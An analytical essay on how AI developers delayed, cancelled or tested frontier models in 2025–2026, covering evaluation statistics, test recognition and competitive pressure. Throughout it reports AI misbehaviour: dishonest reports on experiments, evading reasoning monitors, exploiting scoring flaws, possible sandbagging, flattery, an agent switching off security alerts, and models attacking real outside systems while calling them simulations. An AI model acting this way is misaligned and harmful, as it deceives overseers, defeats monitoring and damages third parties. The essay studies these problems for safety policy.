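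That fault resembles one of the two that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI disclosed it, and it may be milder, but outsiders can't compare the two faults without scores for the cancelled model. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Similar alignment scores are therefore weaker evidence of similar behaviour than they would be for the older model.

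### Mythos and the filters

Anthropic held back Mythos because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and its safeguards weren't ready. Dario Amodei gives the company's account in a reply to a critic, which thezvi reproduces. He says Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026, offered them to a limited set of partners for cyber defence, and waited until it had stronger safeguards in June to make them generally available. He says it would have been "much more economically rational" to release the model to everyone.

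Giving partners access to the model during the delay was more useful than withholding it from everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders using the model fix 10% of the remaining serious flaws in their software each week, and defenders without it fix 2%. In the nine weeks between the announcement on 7 April and the general release on 9 June, the first group would reduce its flaws to 39% of the original number, and the second only to 83%. Amodei says many companies did secure their systems in this period, though he gives no number.

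A limited release protects people only if access stays limited. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Most of the world's software developers were not among the partners, so they had to wait for the general release to use the model on their own code.

By November Anthropic was holding back models again. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he said were not yet good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop treats this pause and the six-week delay as the same, but Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes them as separate. The six weeks apply to pretraining,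 and Amodei gave no end date for the release pause.

The missing end date is reasonable, since a pause meant to last until the filters improve should depend on test results. The pause would be easier to trust if Anthropic published the standard the filters have to meet. The filters can fail by missing dangerous requests or by blocking so much legitimate work that the model loses much of its value. Amodei says Anthropic's biology filters already block enough harmless requests that biologists joke about them and competitors use the overblocking as a selling point. A company under commercial pressure could end the pause by loosening its standard for missed requests, and customers would notice only that the product had become more convenient.

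Scripps News notes that Anthropic kept releasing models in the months before the essay. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced the pause. Tech Trenches concludes that the products that would sell that quarter arrived on schedule. But the system card for those models included scores for an additional internal model, so Anthropic probably had a model to hold back.

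### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, despite a warning from its own testers. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong the following week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Part of the cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of earlier answers. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

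Before the release, the update did well in automated tests and in a small trial with users, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged flattery, but no test in the release process measured it. The company gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

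A vague warning can still be strong evidence. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance of a fault rises from 10% to about 31%. The positive user trial should not have lowered that figure much, because users may like a flattering model at least as much as an honest one. A delay of a few days to turn the testers' unease into a measurable test would have been a small setback compared with the risk of releasing a faulty model.

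OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick partial fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it still had the old weights and ran every copy itself, but it could not take back the advice people had already received.

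| Case | What the developer knew before release | What it had already committed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers felt uneasy, but scores were good | Finished training and a small user trial | Released, then withdrew within days |
| Mythos, February–June 2026 | Strong cyber skills and unfinished safeguards | Internal use | Selected partners first, everyone later |
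| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse results for honesty and scope | An October launch and a base model meant for later versions | Cancelled |
| Newer Anthropic models, November 2026 | Misuse filters below the company's standard | Some planned launches | Held without an end date |

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to add tests for flattery and to let volunteers try some models before release. The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra fits the first promise, since OpenAI blocked the model for its behaviour even though the model had improved in other ways. But GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on tests that OpenAI already had, so we can't tell from the cancellation whether OpenAI would now hold back a model that scored well but made a tester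 uneasy.

### From months to days

That April, before the GPT-4o update came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release.

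OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Critics also objected that some tests used earlier checkpoints rather than the version OpenAI released. The company replied that those checkpoints were practically the same as the released version.

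The efficiency argument is convincing for tests that already exist, because a computer can run thousands of them overnight. It is less convincing for the discoveries that took GPT-4's testers two months, because people have to notice something odd, guess what it means and invent a way to check it. The GPT-4o testers had got only as far as noticing something odd when OpenAI went ahead with the release.

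Testing time also varied between groups. METR had roughly three weeks with early versions of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. That was much longer than some other testers got, but only about an eighth of what GPT-4's testers had.

These figures are old. More outside groups now take part in testing, and some work inside the companies. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has embedded evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, with "employee-like access", although thezvi has disputed that they get everything an employee would. Embedded evaluators can start work while a model is still training, so the number of days they have with the finished model before its release matters less than it did in 2025.

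Outsiders can still find things that a developer's own tests miss. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggested that its biology skills had slightly declined at one level and slightly improved at a higher one. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, as thezvi reports. SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Disagreements like this take time to resolve, because the groups have to work out whether the model changed its behaviour, the tests measured different skills, or one of the tests was faulty.

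OpenAI's release schedule leaves little time to test one model before releasing the next. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by ten or eleven weeks, with a cancelled model in between. A six-month test of GPT-6 Astra that began on its release date would have continued long after its replacement went on sale. More evaluators can divide the work, but they can't find a fault sooner if it appears only after long use.

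### When the cancelled model stays in the building

Cancelling a release protects customers from a faulty model, but the company may still use the model itself. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, according to ITPro. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside and outside the company, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users.

ITPro points out that OpenAI's incidents with rogue agents had come largely from internal evaluations rather than from customers. A lower bar for internal use would therefore apply where most of the known incidents have occurred, although the higher bar for release may partly explain why there were few among customers. There is some justification for a lower bar, since researchers expect faults, can monitor the model closely and need to study it to find out what went wrong. But these reasons only justify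 studying the model in a sandbox, not using it for ordinary research.

OpenAI has a separate check for internal use. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that could have blocked GPT-6 Astra before staff began working with it. If GPT-6.1 Astra went through the same check, it may have passed, because a model can meet the internal standard and still fail the one for customers. OpenAI's later three-stage review also allows different standards inside and outside the company.

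The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would be especially harmful in research. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra describes how a model could corrupt the work that later decisions rely on, for example by giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. A model that is dishonest about what it has done could do this without planning sabotage. Customers often find out that a task is unfinished when they try to use the result, but a researcher who believes a false report that an experiment failed may drop a good idea.

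A company can also withhold a model without a safety concern. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions that it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. The number of models a company withholds is therefore a poor measure of its caution. Knowing which jobs staff gave those models, and whether later models trained on their output, would be more informative.

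OpenAI's plan to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model makes sense if the faults came from the RL stage. The trade-off Jain described suggests they did, because developers usually teach a model to persist at tasks by rewarding persistence in RL. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to investigate the root cause and use RL to reward the right behaviour.

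OpenAI would ideally have finished the investigation before it chose the rewards for the next version, because more RL might only hide dishonesty that came from pretraining. It had little time, since GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale within about seven weeks. OpenAI had also already committed to more training in the same series, because the large RL run it restarted in August was for future versions of Astra.

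*Beware delaying public deployment*, an article from AI Futures Notes, argues that a rule aimed at public release can come too late. Its example is the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a model called Agent-4 takes over a company's AI research and builds a misaligned successor. By the time anyone considered whether to release a later model, people would already have lost the chance to intervene. The article adds that delays can also cause harm, because a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society less time to understand the technology and react.

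The scenario is fictional, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on its details. Model 2 had already helped with Anthropic's research without being released. The warning about the gap is weaker where attackers could use a model immediately, as with Mythos. Giving defenders early access narrowed the gap for the people who most needed to prepare. Anthropic could also have told the public what the model could do without giving everyone access.

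A developer that cancels a release for alignment reasons should restrict internal use too. Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which comes closer to protecting the next generation of models than pausing a release does. OpenAI could limit GPT-6.1 Astra to supervised experiments on its own faults and stop using it for training and evaluation work. OpenAI's September guidelines already call for tracing what a misaligned model has produced. Applying them here would mean checking whether GPT-6.1 Astra wrote or graded any of the data used to train GPT-6.2 Astra, and giving the new model the honesty tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, with the same pass mark.

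## What evaluation can settle in the time allowed

OpenAI could decide about GPT-6.1 Astra fairly easily because the model failed tests the company already had. The decision is harder when a model passes every test, because the developer has to choose when to stop looking for faults. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from December 2026, says that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so any verdict depends on a sample of its behaviour.

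### When to stop testing

A developer can draw up a list of tests and stop when it has run them all. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes testing that becomes more demanding as models become more dangerous. Testers can start by comparing the new model with an older one they already consider safe enough. If that doesn't settle whether the new model is safe enough, they test it for particular skills that most would-be attackers lack. If the model can supply those skills, they may run a simulated attack in which some novices have the model's help and others don't. Trials with people take longer than question sets marked by computer, but they give better evidence.

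Developers have relied heavily on the quick tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Finishing the list also settles little if nobody has decided what would count as a bad result. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in two exercises with experts, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model is still below the CB-2 threshold, but complains that the company hasn't made clear what higher score would have crossed it.

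A fixed period, like Anthropic's 14 days, is easier for outsiders to check because they need only two dates. But it ends on schedule whatever the testers have found, and a thorough investigation can take much longer. Anthropic says METR's agreement to investigate security incidents involving Claude models runs for eight weeks at first. Apollo Research is putting a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR's eight weeks would just fit into a 60-day wait, but Apollo's four months would exceed a 90-day one.

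Testers can also stop once they have measured something precisely enough. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published a tool called optstop that does this automatically. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains the method. As results come in, the tool calculates a credible interval, a range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops the test when the interval is narrow enough, for example when there is a 97% probability that the true rate is within 2.5 percentage points of the estimate. It also stops the test if the interval is still wide but more data barely narrows it. Otherwise the test runs to its planned end.

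Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, most with 200 tasks and ten planned attempts at each. It saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, averaging 81%, and changed the score by an average of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It saved less on pass/fail tests than on tests with graded scores, because each pass/fail result contains less information. It would also have fewer runs to save if fewer than ten attempts per task were planned.

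### Precise results from poor tests

A narrow interval shows that more runs of the same test would give nearly the same answer, but that answer may still be wrong. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A bigger problem is that the test may measure the wrong thing.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, giving the model one attempt at each task. When it later allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Running the original test more times would only have made the 0.15 more precise. The higher score is more relevant to the danger because someone using the model for research can try several times and keep the best result.

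Models can also get a good score without doing the task. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured how often they exploited a flaw in the scoring. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If testers don't catch the cheating, a precise score can greatly overstate what a model can do.

Safety scores can mislead in the same way. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people who need help. Anthropic used this example in a November post about safety tests and warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan adds in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that results can change with small design choices, such as the order of possible answers.

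Improving a test is therefore often a better use of time than repeating it. A stopping rule like optstop's can free computing power for better tests, but a developer could just as easily use the savings to release the model sooner.

### Why testing is falling behind

Models used to answer test questions in seconds, but they can now work on one task for hours or days, and testing that ability takes just as long. In the security tests that led to Anthropic's incidents, single runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The Information reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, expects models will soon be able to work for weeks or indefinitely. He said evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it.

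Some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to UK AISI's *Optimal stopping*, while frequent releases leave less time to run them. Testers can't solve this by cutting every task short. The institute has found that tests with a fixed computing budget can underestimate what models can do, especially newer ones.

Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training about 38 days apart. If a tester runs a week-long task, notices something odd, redesigns the task and runs it again, the two runs alone take more than a third of that interval. Faster chips may shorten the runs, but longer tasks will tend to cancel the gain.

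### What fits into 14 or 60 days

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model misbehaves on tasks that take it a week. One copy can finish two such tasks in a 14-day waiting period and eight in a 60-day one. The developer could run 100 copies at once, which would finish 200 tasks in the shorter period and 800 in the longer one.

If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, which is the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably plausible:

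p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well for 20 runs or more. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table uses the exact formula and assumes that no run fails.

| Copies at once | Runs in 14 days | Upper bound | Runs in 60 days | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 78% | 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 20 | 14% | 80 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 200 | 1.5% | 800 | 0.37% |
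| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 8,000 | 0.04% |

If staff gave the model 10,000 week-long jobs, a bound of 1.5% would still allow misbehavior in 150 of them. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 week-long runs without misbehavior. That takes 1,500 copies in 14 days or 375 in 60 days, with the same total computing time. A developer with enough chips could do it in a week.

A longer wait is more useful when each test depends on the result of the last. Fourteen days is too short for a three-week task and allows at most two rounds of a week-long one, with no time in between to study the results. Sixty days allows up to eight rounds. Testers need those rounds to investigate something unexpected, and extra chips can't replace them because the rounds have to run one after another.

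The same arithmetic explains a safeguard in optstop. If a model fails a dangerous task in all 60 runs, the upper bound on its success rate is about 5%, but a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average has a 74% chance of producing the same result. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times its actual width. It then needs roughly 300 runs to reach the precision it would otherwise reach at 60, which lowers the chance of missing such a model to 22%.

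That extra caution applies only to low scores. If a tester gives 1 for good behaviour and 0 for an attempted escape, a model that rarely tries to escape will score close to 1, so the tool may stop too soon. For rare misbehaviour, the tester should count the attempted escapes instead.

If 200 clean runs repeat the same few tasks, they are weaker evidence than the formula implies. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four runs of the same evaluation all led to attacks on the same real target. If a fault depends mainly on the task, 20 runs of each of ten tasks are closer to ten observations than to 200, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26% instead of 1.5%.

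Someone also has to notice the failures. If monitors catch only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. Anthropic found that a new type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The monitor accepted the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation.

### Models that recognise tests

More runs don't help if a model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested how well nine models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones, using 1,000 examples. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5. The models also often misclassified real use as a test.

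Later that year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of cases. When researchers suppressed some of the internal signals linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Test recognition therefore explained only part of its improvement.

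By November 2026 OpenAI was finding much higher rates. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that six models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of cases in a test called "Respecting warnings", but in only 4.6–23.5% of similar situations in anonymised records of real coding work. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, two OpenAI researchers, made the comparison.

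Surprisingly, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their guesses about the purpose of the test may explain why. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, perhaps because they treated the warning as one of those instructions.

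Testers can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because recognizing a test may raise or lower a model's score, depending on what the model infers the testers want. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, the models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use. This kind of test is useful for comparing a new model with the last one, but not for estimating how often either will fail.

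Testers can make their tests more realistic, but stronger models are better at spotting invented data and suspicious obstacles. OpenAI says that a test one generation finds realistic may be obvious to the next. The problem is also hard to measure, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has acknowledged its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly on it to improve its chances of release.

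Mistaking a real system for a simulation can be more dangerous than the reverse. When some of Anthropic's models reached the real internet during security tests, Mythos 5 repeatedly described it as a simulation and kept attacking. When Anthropic later replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model often continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

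Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took such an action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so repeating the test cannot show how often they would attack a real system.

### Faults that appear only in use

Some faults appear in circumstances the testers didn't think of. Anthropic's checks before release didn't reveal that its models would misbehave so seriously. The company had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that couldn't be solved within its limits. It has since added one, but says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

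At OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent applied this ordinary instruction to security alerts too and turned them off. A tester would be unlikely to think of that situation, but a company whose staff give agents thousands of instructions a day may soon encounter it.

Other faults appear only after several messages. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how a user can gradually change the context of a conversation until a model gives harmful information. Anthropic says a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Testers can simulate long conversations, but the number of possible conversations grows with every message.

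The model may also change after the tests. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish systems that adapt within one conversation, systems that keep notes or memories between conversations, and systems whose weights change as they work. Companies already sell products that do the first two, but changing weights during use is still mainly a research topic.

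A system's answer to an input depends on its state, which includes everything the system has retained. A test before release measures behaviour in the starting state. After a month of use, two customers' copies may be in very different states, even if both still have the original weights. They can then give different answers to the same question, and safeguards that worked at first may weaken.

Testing every copy after every change is impractical. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest running systems through many simulated histories before release, then using monitors to predict how each copy will change. This could find common kinds of drift, but it takes much longer than testing the starting state. A developer with little time could instead limit what the system remembers, or reset it regularly, so that it stays closer to the version that testers examined.

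### The case for gradual release

Keeping a model in the laboratory longer won't prevent faults that can't be found there. The developer will discover them after release, and a gradual release lets it do so while few people are exposed. Real users bring their own files, tools and mistakes, and models are less likely to treat their requests as tests.

Releasing a model to a small group first can also reveal rare faults that laboratory tests would probably miss. If a fault appears once in 10,000 tasks, a laboratory that runs 2,000 tasks has only an 18% chance of seeing it. A small group of customers who give the model 100,000 tasks would see it about ten times. In a full release with 100 million tasks, it would appear about 10,000 times. The small release therefore gives the developer a good chance to fix the fault after 0.1% of the harm it would cause in a full release.

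Faults found during internal use can also improve later tests. After one long-running model misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations to check whether new safeguards would catch the misbehaviour. The new safeguards caught considerably more of it, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. Without the internal use, the company would not have known which situations to recreate.

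The main objection to gradual release is that the first ten failures happen to real people. This may be acceptable if the model gives ten rude answers, but not if one of the ten helps somebody make a weapon. Gradual release reduces how often a fault can cause harm, but not how much harm it does each time. In the waiting inequality, it raises the chance of finding a fault but lets some of the harm happen first.

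It also depends on someone recognising the harm. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days because many users could see what was wrong. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that GPT-4o still appeared to contribute to delusions and suicides after the rollback. The post is angry and was written in an afternoon, so it is weak evidence about the number of cases. But the argument is plausible, because a model can flatter too much without being obviously ridiculous, and people whose delusions it confirms are unlikely to report a fault.

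Developers should use gradual release to look for faults that people will notice and that the company can reverse. Before release, they should concentrate on faults that would be unacceptable even once. The Frontier Model Forum also treats the reversibility of a release as a reason to adjust when testing happens. Publishing weights requires the most testing beforehand because the company cannot recall them.

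### When testing causes the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. They had become focused on solving the test and tried to get information about it. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The incident led OpenAI to pause training in August.

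Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies during security tests. Meta and Anthropic said that faulty test environments had given the models internet access.

A rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented any of these break-ins, because they happened during the tests. The tests may have made them more likely. Testers often turn off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so the version in the laboratory can be more dangerous than the one customers will get. Anthropic thinks its models would be unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to carry out an attack and more safeguards are active.

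Dangerous tests need their own safety check, similar to the safety cases OpenAI proposes for RL runs. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on isolation alone.

Longer testing also makes an accident more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each run without safeguards has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The 3,000 runs needed to bring the upper bound down to 0.1% would cause $30 million of damage on average, more than the $20 million that a week's delay costs in the earlier example. Stopping when the result is precise enough would reduce both the risk of an accident and the cost of delay.

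Safer tests can be less informative. Cutting off the internet protects outsiders, but a model that expects access may notice that something is wrong. In November Ryan reported that Anthropic had temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access and had added live monitoring to the web-search tests that still need access. Testers can limit the loss of information by starting in an isolated environment and allowing more access only after the model has behaved well there.

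Developers also need time to check that their tests went as planned. Anthropic's first search of its records missed an incident from January 2026, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic now sets requirements for partners that run unreleased models without security safeguards. A government that ordered more outside testing would need similar requirements, because a model could reach the internet from any additional test site.

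## Rivals, regulators and the power to make developers wait

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026 without knowing whether their competitors would do the same. In a statement on 30 November, OpenAI complained that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It said its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost".

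An example with two developers, A and B, shows the problem. Each must decide whether to finish testing its current model before using it to build the next one. The table gives invented gains and losses in millions of dollars, compared with what each company would earn if both waited. These figures include the damage that an accident at either company would do to both.

| | B waits | B goes ahead |
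|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −250, B: +50 |
| A goes ahead | A: +50, B: −250 | A: −200, B: −200 |

Both companies would rather wait together than go ahead together and lose $200 million each. But A is $50 million better off going ahead whatever B does. If B waits, A gains $50 million instead of nothing, and if B goes ahead, A loses $200 million instead of $250 million. B faces the same choice, so both go ahead. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

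A promise to wait wouldn't help, because each company would gain by breaking it. A penalty of more than $50 million would deter companies from going ahead. If inspectors caught only one breach in four, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to average more than $50 million per breach.

The companies may have less reason to cheat than this. Suppose an accident would bring regulation so strict that a company going ahead alone would lose $50 million instead of gaining it. A would then go ahead only if it expected B to. Companies in that position need a way to check on each other more than they need penalties. OpenAI's complaint fits this case, although any company would like people to think it would wait if its rivals did.

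### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, even if its rivals carried on. It dropped that promise in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

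Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, it would lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models, and the least careful developers would set the pace. Amodei's other reason for staying ahead is what he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

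thezvi replies that a company that races to build superintelligence in order to set a good example also encourages others to race. By Amodei's own account, Anthropic could set an example from second place, only less powerfully.

If every developer adopted the new condition and promised to pause only when it had a significant lead, none would have to pause in a close race, which is when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

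It isn't clear how much of Anthropic's opposition to a pause depends on competition. Amodei says a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone stopped together. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If he would, the main task is making an agreement that others will keep. Otherwise, an agreement would not be enough, and the dispute is about whether Anthropic can make its models safe.

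### What the later delays show

Anthropic has since delayed pretraining for at least six weeks without its rivals doing the same. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Google kept releasing models in the meantime, including four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI weaken the claim that a company can't wait unless its rivals do too. Both stayed among the leaders, and Anthropic went public during the period when it had originally planned to start pretraining. But both chose to wait only weeks. The old pledge had no time limit, so it could have kept Anthropic from training a stronger model for a year or more while it solved a difficult safety problem. Nothing in 2026 shows that a company would accept so long a delay.

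Some of the waiting also benefited Anthropic directly. For example, better security protects its weights from thieves even if no one else improves theirs. Anthropic has avoided promising investors that it will go slowly. Its share prospectus, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

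Rivals have followed each other's example on steps that demanded little of them and didn't require a company to stop work for six weeks. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei's first essay in September. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. OpenAI published a measure of its pretraining progress in November, and Microsoft soon published a score of its own.

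### Limits based on prediction

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes using perplexity, the measure OpenAI published, to set limits that no developer would cross until people could better understand and monitor AI models.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Let p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N be the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next. Then

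log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower value means better predictions.

Pachocki's figures are log-perplexities on OpenAI's internal code. The last two columns convert them, assuming natural logarithms, and the probability is a geometric mean.

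| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects major new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki says mathematical results came "one after another" once OpenAI reached a score of about 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. Models would then improve the main process that makes their successors more capable, probably faster than people could improve alignment and monitoring.

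He doesn't propose a number for the first limit. Developers could move past it after reaching a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad intentions in a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

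An important advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that developers can forecast it from smaller runs. A limit could therefore apply before a run starts, when most safety tests can't be done because the model doesn't exist yet.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses:

- Developers use different training data and test sets, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
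- It misses progress outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Text is never fully predictable, so there is a lowest possible score, but nobody knows what it is. Near that floor, a small improvement in the score could hide a large gain in ability.

The third is the most serious for a safety limit. thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress between the two models. A developer could obey such a limit today by stopping pretraining just short of it and using the saved computing power for RL.

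The first is easier to fix. Models split text into tokens in different ways, which changes their average uncertainty per token. Suppose two models each have a total uncertainty of 200 about the same 1,000-byte file, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their log-perplexities would be 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests using such a measure. He could compare MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models only because Microsoft split text the same way and had permission to use OpenAI's test set.

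A limit would also give developers whose models were close to it a reason to cheat for a lower score, when they normally want a higher one. A developer could, for instance, leave out training data that resembled the test. To guard against this, an outsider would need to choose the test text and run the actual model weights on it.

Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, possibly for legal reasons. It has just sold shares to the public and, according to thezvi, must observe a quiet period until 14 December.

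### Limits that depend on safeguards

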